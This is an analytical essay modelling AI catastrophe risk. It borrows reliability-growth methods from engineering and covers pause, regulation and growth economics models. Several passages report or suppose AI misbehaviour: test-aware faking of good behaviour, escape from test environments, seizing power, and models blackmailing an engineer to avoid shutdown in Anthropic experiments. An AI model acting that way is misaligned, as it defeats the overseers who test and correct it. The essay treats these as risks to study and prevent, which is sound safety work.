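Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* plausibly attributes the Navy's low figure for infant mortality partly to the practice of testing and running in equipment before putting it into service. The early failures still happened, but in trials that the maintenance records did not cover.

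### A test for a trend

When a machine fails repeatedly, engineers can use the Laplace test to check whether its failure rate is changing. If the rate is constant, failures are equally likely at any time in the observation period, so their average time should be close to the midpoint. If most of them come before the midpoint, the machine is probably improving.

For n failures in a period of length T, the test statistic is

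W = (sum of the failure times − nT/2) / (T√(n/12))

If the failure rate is constant, the sum of the failure times has an expected value of nT/2 and a standard deviation of T√(n/12). W then approximately follows a standard normal distribution and would fall below −1.64 only about 5% of the time.

In an example from NIST, a system tested for 1,500 hours failed after 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours. Seven of the ten failures came in the first half. The times add up to 5,683 hours, compared with the 7,500 expected under a constant rate, so W is −1.33. A constant rate would produce a value this low about 9% of the time, so the result suggests a falling rate but isn't conclusive. Another standard test, designed for the kind of decline engineers see most often, gives a probability of about 1%. Lindqvist (2014), in *Trend testing for NHPP*, warns that both tests can miss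 a bathtub curve because the early and late failures balance each other.

### How fixing failures lowers the rate

The system in NIST's example was improving because engineers ran it until it failed, looked for the cause, changed the design and ran it again. Engineers call the resulting fall in the failure rate reliability growth.

In 1964 J. T. Duane found that in such tests the average time per failure, plotted against total running time with logarithmic scales on both axes, fell roughly on a straight line. He calculated the average at each failure by dividing the total running time by the number of failures so far. His equipment included hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, according to a guide from SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society. In NIST's example the average time per failure was 14 hours at the third failure, 119 at the sixth and 148 at the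 tenth.

A straight line on Duane's plot means that the expected number of failures by time t is

N(t) = c·t^b

because t/N(t) is then t^(1−b)/c, whose logarithm rises in a straight line with the logarithm of t. The slope is 1 − b. The failure rate at time t is the derivative of N(t):

c·b·t^(b−1)

which falls if b is below 1. Larry Crow later turned this into a full statistical model for the US Army, in which failures occur at random at the rate given by the formula. JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026) notes that statisticians also call this rate a Weibull intensity. The formula is the same as that of the Weibull hazard, with b in place of the shape k. But a Weibull hazard describes one item up to its only failure, while Crow's model follows a system through many failures and repairs.

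NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* fits the formula to the ten failures and estimates b at 0.48 and c at 0.29. The system failed once every 150 hours on average over the whole test, but only about once every 310 hours by the end. The 310-hour estimate is rough because there were so few failures, and its 80% confidence interval runs from 158 to 549 hours.

Slopes on Duane's plot usually lie between 0.3, for a barely effective programme, and 0.6, for one close to the best that industry achieves. Cutting the failure rate tenfold takes more than 2,000 times as much running time at a slope of 0.3, 100 times as much at 0.5, and 46 times as much at 0.6. In the model, the failure rate stays constant once the engineers stop fixing things.

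For software, Goel and Okumoto proposed a model in 1979 that allows a faster decline. They assumed that a program starts with an expected K faults, each of which causes a failure at the same constant rate g, and that programmers remove every fault the first time it causes a failure without adding new ones. The expected number of failures by time t is then

N(t) = K(1 − exp(−gt))

and the failure rate is K·g·exp(−gt). Each fault has a constant hazard, and the program improves only because fewer faults remain. Under Crow's model the expected number of failures grows without limit, but here it can never exceed K. NIST recommends a curve of this form, which it calls the exponential law, when the points on a Duane plot bend away from a straight line.

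The ten failures in NIST's example are too few to choose between the models, and the choice matters a great deal for the future. The best fit of the Goel-Okumoto model has a K of 12.8 and a g of 0.001 per hour, which leads to these forecasts:

| Model | Failures in the next 1,500 hours | Failures in the next 15,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, averaged over the test | 10 | 100 |
| Crow, but fixing stops now | 4.8 | 48 |
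| Crow, fixing continues | 4.0 | 22 |
| Goel-Okumoto, fixing continues | 2.2 | 2.8 |

Both growth models count all failures alike, but testing removes the common ones first. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* notes that less probable failures take longer to find, so testing has diminishing returns. Suppose a system has three flaws, which cause failures once every 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours on average, and engineers fix each flaw as soon as it causes a failure. After 1,000 hours of testing, the expected failure rate has fallen by 96%, but there is a 90% chance that the rarest flaw remains. If that flaw is the one that could cause a catastrophe, nearly all of the improvement in the failure rate does nothing to reduce the danger.

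### What AI developers would need to learn from failures

Reliability growth is the best precedent for hoping that the hazard from AI will fall with experience. But failure rates fell in these tests only because engineers saw the failures, survived them and found their true causes, and because the fixes still worked in the next version. If people notice 80% of AI failures, diagnose 80% of those correctly, and 80% of the resulting fixes carry over, only about half of all failures lead to lasting improvement. It is also unknown how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard.

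Each of these conditions is harder to meet with AI than with a jet engine. A capable AI might hide its faults by behaving well whenever it detects signs of a test, which an engine cannot do. Engineers can cut open a broken part to find out why it failed, but the cause of a model's behaviour lies in billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Nobody would be left after a catastrophe to apply its lessons.

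### The attempt that allows no retry

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers have to survive their failures to learn from them. Developers can do this only before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, they argue, but the methods developed then have to work afterward, when conditions are different. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs after launch.

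Yudkowsky and Soares need only one probability, the chance that methods which passed every earlier test fail in the first decisive case, and do not assume a constant hazard. If that chance is 90%, the risk is 90%, even if the hazard would fall permanently to zero after a success. They openly assume that the failure is final. A falling failure rate among earlier systems does not by itself refute the argument, since the space probe may also have improved steadily on the ground. The argument depends on how much the decisive case differs from everything before it.

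Critics reply that more capable AI may not be very different from the systems before it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022), accepted that developers have to get the first critical attempt right, but argued that they can learn from earlier failures. If AI becomes more capable gradually and companies deploy each version widely, weaker systems should fail in smaller ways and reveal problems that also affect stronger ones.

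Gradual deployment doesn't reduce the total risk unless people learn from it. Suppose a single leap to a very powerful AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe. Dividing the leap into ten equal steps leaves the total at 30% if each step has a tenth of the cumulative hazard. If what developers learn at each step halves the hazard of the next, the total drops to about 7%. But if each step also makes the AI twice as dangerous, the effects cancel and the total is 30% again.

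Smaller failures also have to resemble the large one if developers are to learn from them how to prevent it. Studying a chatbot that invents a legal case can help developers understand fabrication, but perhaps tells them little about an AI that waits until it is strong enough to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that no earlier test can reproduce the decisive conditions exactly, but it doesn't follow that every fix will fail under those conditions. Whether fixes made in one setting work in another is partly an empirical question, and Anthropic has begun to collect evidence on it.

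### Do alignment fixes carry over?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this. The failure was visible, and it was harmless because it occurred in a simulation. Anthropic thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation (Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, 2026).

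The obvious fix, training models on situations much like those in the test, improved their scores on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour. A less direct approach worked better. Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise users facing ethical dilemmas, and the models' misbehaviour in the original test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

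The results have lasted through several generations of models. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of cases, but according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. This is evidence of reliability growth, but it is weaker than a falling line on Duane's plot because a model might also get a perfect score by recognising the test. After the failed first fix, the test results alone would have been misleading, because the measured failure rate fell while the models' wider behaviour hardly changed.

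The same fix can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models should behave before giving them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. A company therefore can't assume that training that worked on last year's model will have the same effect on a new one.

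The evidence suggests that fixes sometimes carry over but that developers can't yet count on that. None of the evidence comes from a model that could have taken over the world, so we can learn little from it about the decisive case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

### When every release starts again

If fixes don't carry over, a new AI release goes through its own period of infant mortality, as an overhauled engine does. Suppose that a release's cumulative hazard after t years is A√t, where A is a constant. This is a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.5, so the release is most dangerous when it is new. A single release used for five years has a cumulative hazard of A√5, or about 2.24A. If the developer instead replaces it every six months, each of the ten releases has a cumulative hazard of A√0.5. Their total is about 7.07A, which is √10, or about 3.2, times as much.

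If the single release carries a 10% risk of catastrophe over the five years, more frequent releases have the following effect:

| Releases in five years | Cumulative hazard compared with one release | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 21% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 28% |
| 60 | 7.7 | 56% |

For other Weibull shapes, dividing a period equally among n successive releases multiplies the cumulative hazard by n^(1−k), where k is the shape parameter. Replacement doesn't change the cumulative hazard if k is 1, and lowers it if k is above 1, because each release is then replaced before it reaches its most dangerous age.

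One possible remedy is to run in each AI release before use, as the Navy does with equipment. If each of the ten releases spends its first month in a sealed test environment and only the other five months in use, the risk falls from 28% to 18%, because the first month contains 41% of a release's hazard. This works only if failures during the test stay contained, as a pump failure does in a dockyard, and a capable AI might escape the test environment.

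Regular resets can also produce a nearly constant hazard. With a new release every six months, the cumulative hazard grows by the same amount every half-year (0.067 a year in the example), even though each release's hazard falls from its first day. Assuming a constant yearly risk would give the right total at the end of each release, as long as developers carried nothing over from one release to the next.

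Once fixes carry over from one release to the next, the failure rate begins to fall instead of staying constant. For ten releases to carry no more total risk than one, each release's hazard curve would have to be about 31% lower than the previous one's. The reduction would have to be larger if each release were also more capable of doing harm.

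## Risk that comes with time and risk that comes with progress

If every new AI release is most dangerous at the start, releasing models less often lowers the total risk. But it also means living with the dangers of current models for more years. Whether a slowdown helps therefore depends on whether risk is counted per year or per advance.

Gan takes the distinction between state risk and step risk from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and compares the two to the dangers of a mountaineering expedition. Each day high up adds state risk, and each stretch of the climb adds step risk. A slower party spends more days on the mountain but still has to climb every stretch.

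### The arithmetic of a slowdown

Let A be the level of technology, h(A) the state hazard per year at that level, and q(A) the step hazard for each unit of advance. If technology advances at speed v, the hazard rate is h(A) + q(A)·v. Crossing a small interval dA takes dA/v years. Multiplying the hazard rate by that time and summing over all levels gives the cumulative hazard:

H = ∫ h(A)/v dA + ∫ q(A) dA

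The speed appears only in the first integral, so slower progress adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged.

Suppose an AI milestone is ten years away at the present speed. The state hazard along the way is 1% a year, and the advances needed to reach it carry a total step hazard of 0.10.

| Route to the milestone | Years | State hazard | Step hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
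| Twice the present speed | 5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Present speed | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Present speed after a five-year pause | 15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 22% |
| Half the present speed | 20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 26% |

The pause raises the risk here because nobody uses it for anything. If five years of safety research during the pause halved every later hazard, the total hazard would be 0.15, with 0.05 from the pause and 0.10 from the period after it, and the chance of catastrophe would be 14%. A pause lowers the overall risk if the research done during it removes more risk than the extra time adds.

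Stopping for good, by contrast, avoids the step risk altogether. In the example, the chance of catastrophe within ten years of stopping is 10%, compared with 18% for reaching the milestone at the present speed. The chance rises to 18% after twenty years and 63% after a century.

### The case for speed

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a world in which all risk is state risk and the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Technology includes everything that affects the hazard, from the ability to engineer pathogens to the ability to make vaccines. It always advances and passes each level exactly once. The cumulative hazard is then the first integral, and advancing faster through any level makes it smaller.

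Faster progress can lower the total risk yet look like a mistake to the people living through it, because it raises the risk in the early years. Suppose technology has to pass through four stages, with hazards of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 0.2% a year, and the world is safe afterwards. The total risk is 30% if each stage lasts twenty years and 16% if each lasts ten. But over the first twenty years, the faster world has a 5.8% chance of catastrophe and the slower one only 2%, because the faster world spends ten of those years in the more dangerous second stage.

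The cumulative hazard may also be infinite, if later technology never becomes safe enough. Catastrophe is then certain at any speed, so going faster cannot make it more likely, but it can make it happen much sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that an acceleration can shorten a civilisation's life expectancy in this case. A world that stops at a hazard of 0.01% a year lasts 10,000 years on average, while one that advances quickly to a permanent 1% lasts about a hundred years after it gets there. The risk of eventual catastrophe is 100% in both worlds, but that figure leaves out how long they last, which is most of what people care about.

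So far the model includes no reason for technology to become safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add one by introducing a planner, an idealised government that can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the planner spends a growing share on safety. The hazard rises, then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one for pollution.

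The hazard falls fast enough to leave a chance of surviving forever only if extra consumption loses its value quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure how quickly it does so with γ, which must be above 1. If γ is 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for its total over time to be finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

They illustrate the result with a simulation that uses a γ of 1.5, growth of 2% a year, and a hazard of about 0.1% a year today. The hazard peaks in about 25 years and eventually falls by about 0.4% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving forever is 65%. A sudden jump of ten years' progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of risk.

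This effect is small and takes a long time to appear. On the simulated path, the hazard stays above today's level for more than a century. The chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years is roughly 14% with growth, compared with roughly 10% if technology and the hazard stayed where they are. Growth becomes the safer choice only after about three centuries. A commenter in the forum discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* raised this objection to an earlier essay by Aschenbrenner, noting that stagnation might be better if risk is low now but has a high peak ahead.

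According to a *Summary* of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, he thought Aschenbrenner's 2020 model was the best argument for the time of perils. He objected that consumption drives the risk in that model, while technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks in practice. In the 2024 model, the hazard rises with technology unless the planner acts, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. It does answer this objection, but the result now depends on a government that weighs safety against consumption correctly, and they cite work arguing that real governments are far from doing so.

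### A counterexample

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show how their conclusion can fail. Suppose the hazard is A·x, where x stands for safety measures that improve on their own schedule, whatever happens to technology:

x = 1/(1 + t)²

If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of surviving forever is 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, it advances faster than the safety measures, so the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

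The proof that speed is harmless therefore applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and note that supporting vaccines while discouraging the tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down research in general. Proposals to pace AI are also selective. They would slow the growth of AI capabilities while safety research continued, so a theorem about slowing everything equally does not count against them.

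### Is permanent stagnation fatal?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that stagnation makes survival impossible, because a world that stops at any level of technology keeps that level's hazard forever. They imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The hazard might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one standoff would presumably end in catastrophe. The December 2025 version of the paper keeps the claim. According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary by the business newsletter 2PM, stagnation is safe "only if the current technology state poses no such risks".

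This is a constant-hazard argument. It explicitly assumes that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, which implies that a society whose technology stops advancing never gets better at managing the technology it already has.

Their own counterexample shows how much this matters. If technology stays at its starting level of 1 while safety measures keep improving, the cumulative hazard is 1 and the chance of surviving forever is 37%, compared with 14% under slow growth and zero under fast growth. In this example, permanent stagnation is the safest of the three.

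The same test applies to the simulation. Suppose technology stops advancing when the hazard is 0.1% a year, but governments learn from close calls and gradually reduce it. If the hazard halves every 50 years, the total risk over all time is 7%. If it halves every 500 years, the total is 51%. The growth path in the simulation has a total risk of 35%, so stagnation is safer even in the long run if the hazard halves at least once every 300 years or so.

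It is doubtful that learning could continue like that. Two nuclear powers can set up a hotline or dismantle warheads without inventing anything, but there are only so many such measures, and the knowledge of how to make a pathogen keeps spreading. Engineers' models of reliability growth also differ: the expected total number of failures is finite under the Goel-Okumoto model but not under Crow's. If the hazard levels off at 0.001% a year, catastrophe is again certain eventually, with an average wait of about 100,000 years.

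Trammell and Aschenbrenner could reply that learning to avoid a war is itself a technology, so a society that learns isn't stagnating. That definition would save their claim about stagnation, but the claim would then be an argument only against a world where all learning had stopped, which nobody proposes.

### When the advance itself is dangerous

With step risk, the effect of speed depends on how dangerous it is to do several things at once. In the 2024 version, the hazard rate from new technology is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time needed for the same progress, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ−1).

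If the risk from each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way, ζ is 1 and speed doesn't affect the total risk. If ζ is 2, perhaps because simultaneous experiments overstretch the people watching them, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed reduces the total risk by about 29%.

Faster progress can lower total risk if the planner responds well. In the simulation, a brief acceleration while the planner is already spending on safety does this as long as ζ is below 5. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on this result because it assumes that one safety measure covers every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does that, but protective equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself does not.

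They also concede that if risk comes only from making advances, complete stagnation is the safest path, because a world that stops advancing never reaches the dangerous discoveries. Faster progress can still be safer than slower progress if both eventually reach the same dangerous discoveries.

A year later, in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) shifted the emphasis from asking whether an acceleration lowers the risk to asking which growth rate minimises it. They conclude that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". In another passage that 2PM quotes, they allow step risk to rise more than proportionally with speed. The safest growth rate can then be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

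It is easy to see why, and also why the result is weaker than it sounds. Suppose that ζ is 2 and that the step hazard per year, at the present speed, is c times the state hazard. Going m times as fast divides the state risk by m and multiplies the step risk by m, so the total is proportional to

1/m + c·m

which is smallest when m is 1/√c. If the two hazards are now equal, the present speed is the safest. If step hazard is four times as large, half the present speed is the safest, and if it is a hundred times as large, a tenth. The safest speed is never zero, but it can be far below today's.

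2PM takes the paper to mean that "slower progress only becomes safer under extremely narrow conditions". In this calculation, slower progress is safer as long as step hazard exceeds state hazard. That is not a narrow condition for AI, where many of the fears concern the next, more capable system, though nobody has measured the ratio of the two hazards.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan's 2026 model of a frontier AI company includes state and step hazard together, and adds the learning that Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about stagnation leaves out. With A as the capability of the company's best model, the hazard rate per month is

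[h(A) + q(A)·v]·exp(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge. It reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion, and each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves them. This knowledge carries over, so research done this month also protects people from next year's models, unless the knowledge goes out of date.

The scenario is the AI Futures Project's eighteen-month takeoff, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The company normally uses 5% of its computing power (compute) for safety research, and a month of research at that level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Using all of its compute for safety multiplies safety compute by twenty but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns.

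Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. The second promise is needed because a longer delay would let a foreign rival catch up.

Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, or 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes about 5.8 halvings. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months for everything, so the ceiling is feasible if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, the safety research alone takes more than 30 months, and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

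One policy that can keep them is "learn-then-replay". The company stops development for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. By the end of the year, its compute has quadrupled. It then follows the development schedule it would have followed at full speed, reaching every milestone exactly a year late. This takes one eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research.

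This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that level, the first year reduces later hazards about sevenfold, research during the replay reduces the final hazard another sixteenfold, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%. At the full assumed productivity, the chance is 2%. Customers receive no service for thirty months, but they lose only 13% of the value they would have received over five years, because most of that value comes later.

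### The number nobody has measured

All of this depends on how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, which nobody has measured. Gan derives the 8.3% from the AI Futures Project's judgment that risk-based regulation could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan models that regulation as an initial twelve-month pause during which compute stays constant, then solves for the research productivity that would bring the chance of catastrophe to 40%.

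The answer depends heavily on that judgment. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would give a productivity less than half as high, and the two promises would be incompatible. The 8% is therefore best read as a conditional result, which a regulator can use to see how productive safety research would have to be for the policy to work.

The model also shows what different rules would do if safety research achieved nothing at all:

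| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% |
| Twelve-month pause at the start, then full effort | 70% |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | 80% |
| AI research may use only models at least 21 months old | 92% |

The last two rules make development take longer, which adds state risk without any benefit. The ban on recent models does the most harm because it slows development mainly near the end, when the models are most dangerous to have around.

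The pause lowers the risk even though nobody learns anything from it, because the early model is fairly safe to live with and the company's compute keeps growing while it waits. When the company resumes, it moves through the dangerous levels faster and finishes only about five months late. But this benefit requires the step hazard to be proportional to speed, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case of ζ equal to 1. If ζ is higher, moving faster through the last stages after a pause could cancel or reverse the benefit. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about international agreements that leave compute idle, since AI might advance extremely quickly if such an agreement broke down.

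### When to slow down

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time to come late, when the risk of going too fast is highest and smarter AIs can help with alignment research. It criticises fixed limits on research compute because they mostly add time at low levels of capability.

Gan's basic scenario supports the opposite conclusion. In the first month, pausing adds only 0.002 to the cumulative hazard, while a month of safety research at the usual rate removes about 0.12 from the hazard still ahead. The net benefit of pausing turns negative just before month 16, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. A twelve-month pause at the start, with the freed research compute going to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

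The disagreement is largely about whether early safety research stays useful. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what companies learn at the start no longer applies to the final models, Gan finds that the best time to begin the pause is about month nine. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, only slightly below the 30% for pausing immediately, but the models have to be safe enough to live with during the pause. Anthropic's mixed results on whether alignment fixes carry over suggest that losing some of the early research's value is realistic, but they don't show how much would be lost.

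### A cap of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project's preferred rule limits risk instead of speed. Independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the existential risk each company poses over a specific coming period. The regulator would take a weighted average of the estimates and require it to stay below a limit, for example 1% per company per month.

Even so, the example would permit a 51% chance of catastrophe over two years if three companies stayed at the cap, since their cumulative hazard would be 3 × 24 × 0.01, or 0.72. Over thirty months, the chance would be 59%.

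The calculation puts every company exactly at the cap in every month. It also takes the assessors' estimates as correct and the companies' dangers as separate. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Three companies over two years | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Each at the cap, with separate causes | 51% |
| Each at the cap, but one shared cause threatens all three | 21% |
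| Each averages half the cap | 30% |
| Each at the cap, but the true risk is three times the assessed risk | 88% |

The last row matters most in practice. Assessors would have to distinguish a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one for an event that has never happened, under pressure from companies that want a low number. The AI Futures Project lists both problems among the weaknesses of its proposal.

A monthly cap is also awkward to apply to step risk. If a single training run carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, waiting four months before starting it does not bring it under a 1% monthly cap. A company could comply by splitting the run into five smaller ones, a month apart, each with a 1% chance. The total risk would still be about 5%, unless the company learned something between runs.

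With state risk, a company whose existing model is above the cap cannot comply just by stopping development. It has to withdraw the model or guard it better. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage over compute limits, which would let a company keep using a misaligned model as long as it developed the next one slowly.

The cap also gives companies little reason to prepare. In Gan's scenario, the hazard at full speed does not reach the cap until month 13, so a company can comply for the first year without any extra safety research. If it then slows down just enough to stay under the cap, it finishes within the one-year deadline at the assumed research productivity, but falls 25 months behind if research is half as productive. The AI Futures Project likewise concedes that its assessments might reward low risk in the near term without adequately rewarding long-run safety research.

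Readers' replies on the AI Futures Project's blog are mainly about law and enforcement. One reader estimates that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, which could be after AI has fully automated coding. Another answers that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. A third points out that METR's employee-level access at Anthropic, the only demonstrated case, is voluntary, so a company could withdraw such access just when an audit might lead to limits on its training. Delay may matter less in the early months, since most of the danger in Gan's scenario comes near the end, but a rule that arrives after the takeoff would be too late to reduce any of it.

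Other proposals avoid estimating a monthly risk. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes specifying thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and acting once AI crosses one. Such a threshold is easier to check than a probability, but it doesn't show how much risk builds up before or after AI crosses it.

Gan mentions an alternative, a budget that would limit cumulative hazard directly. A budget of 0.105 for all the companies together would hold the chance of catastrophe to 10%, whether development took one year or ten. Each month with a dangerous model and each risky advance would use up some of the budget, so companies could not comply merely by spreading the same danger over more months. The regulator would still need accurate estimates of the hazard, and would have to decide what to do if the budget ran out before the work was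 finished.

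## How the shape of the hazard changes the verdict on building AI

A regulator who limits the hazard from AI still has to decide how much danger the benefits are worth. Economists and philosophers have tried to work this out by weighing faster growth and longer lives against the chance of extinction. Most of their models include a constant hazard, though not always of extinction. Changing it reverses some of their conclusions and hardly affects others.

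### Forty years of AI, or none

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. An economics journal published the final version in 2024. After T years of use, consumption per person is e^(0.1T) times today's level, and the chance that humanity has survived is

S(T) = exp(−δT)

where δ is the yearly hazard of extinction. Jones openly assumes that this hazard is constant. He also treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once, so only the total hazard matters and not the order of the dangerous years.

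Running the AI for another year gives everyone a chance δ of losing all their remaining years, and raises their consumption in those years by 10%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the ratio of the value people place on a year of life to what they consume in a year. US estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, or six times an average person's annual consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if δ times this ratio is below 0.1, so the ratio must be below 10 if δ is 1%, and below 5 if δ is 2%.

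With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, and the ratio after T years is 6 + 0.1T. At a hazard of 1%, the ratio reaches its limit of 10 after 40 years. By then consumption has risen 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is one in three. At a hazard of 2%, the limit is 5, which is already below today's ratio of 6, so the society should never switch the AI on. Jones says the hazard rates are "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to them.

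### A hazard that falls with use

Jones does not model a hazard that changes while the AI is running. The following calculation is new. It keeps the rest of his model but has the hazard start at 2% a year and halve every ten years, as it might if developers learned from experience.

1. The cumulative hazard after T years is 0.02 × (10/ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/10)). At 40 years this is 0.289 × 15/16, or 0.271.
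2. The chance of survival is exp(−0.271), or 76%.
3. Logarithmic utility after 40 years is 6 + 0.1 × 40, or 10, compared with 6 today.
4. Expected utility is 0.763 × 10, or about 7.6.

Building AI therefore has a higher expected utility (7.6) than never starting (6). Under a constant 2% hazard, the same 40 years would give only 4.5, so never starting would be better.

Continuing is now always better than stopping, whether at forty years or any other point, because the total risk can never exceed 25% while logarithmic utility grows without limit. But expected utility first dips to 5.97 after about three and a half years and does not get back to 6 until year seven, so a planner who asked only whether the next year was worthwhile would never start. That test finds the best stopping point under a constant hazard, because the expected loss from another year of risk can only rise as life becomes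 more valuable. If the hazard falls, the planner has to compare whole paths and be confident that it will fall before seeing it happen.

The result also depends on risk aversion, which is γ in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and equals 1 for logarithmic utility. If risk aversion is 2, utility in the same units is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. After 40 years, utility is 6.98. Multiplying that by the 76% chance of survival gives 5.3, which is less than the 6 from never starting. No shorter or longer period does better than never starting either.

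Here are the best lengths of use for several hazard paths, with the total risk of extinction in brackets:

| Hazard while the AI runs | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, constant | 40 years (33%) | 4.5 years (4%) |
| 1%, doubling every ten years | 6 years (7%) | 3 years (3%) |
| 1%, halving every ten years | for ever (13%) | 13 years (8%) |
| 2% a year, constant | never start | never start |
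| 2%, halving every ten years | for ever (25%) | never start |

The shape of the hazard matters in both columns, but with a risk aversion of 2, a total risk above 1/7 (about 14%) is unacceptable whatever the shape. Utility is 6 now and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would not justify a chance of survival below 6/7.

In Houlden (2024), *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, the risk arrives gradually and the economy grows by 2% a year even without AI. This growth alone cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15 in one case, because switching the AI off no longer means giving up all growth. Houlden also lets the hazard fall while society pauses to do safety research. If it falls by about 10% a year, a five-year pause reduces a 1% hazard to 0.6%, and a thirteen-year pause reduces it to 0.27%. The hazard then stays constant while the AI runs, so people learn nothing about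 safety from using it. A later correction to the code revealed worthwhile pauses that the original search had missed.

### When values matter more than the hazard

The second model in *The A.I. Dilemma* does not assume a constant hazard of extinction. Humanity faces a single risk when it adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality |
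|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If the risk is drawn only once, the hazard has no shape over time, and the verdict depends mainly on risk aversion. If risk aversion is 2, going from 10% growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. Lower mortality raises it far more, because extra years of life don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. In the last column, AI cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

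That column rests on the unstated assumption that no danger of extinction remains after adoption. In the equations, a lasting extinction hazard affects a person the same way as ordinary mortality. If AI saved 0.5% of people a year from disease but left a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction, the two would cancel, and the acceptable risk would fall from 29% back to 4.9%. The effect is even larger for a planner who gives more weight to the future. In one such case, with infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, Jones finds that halving mortality makes a 91% risk acceptable, but the same lasting hazard would reduce that to 3%.

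Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build the AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He again uses a single risk, this time at the end of a period of 5 to 20 years. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. In his baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is avoidable, and the best spending level is 15.8% of GDP for ten years.

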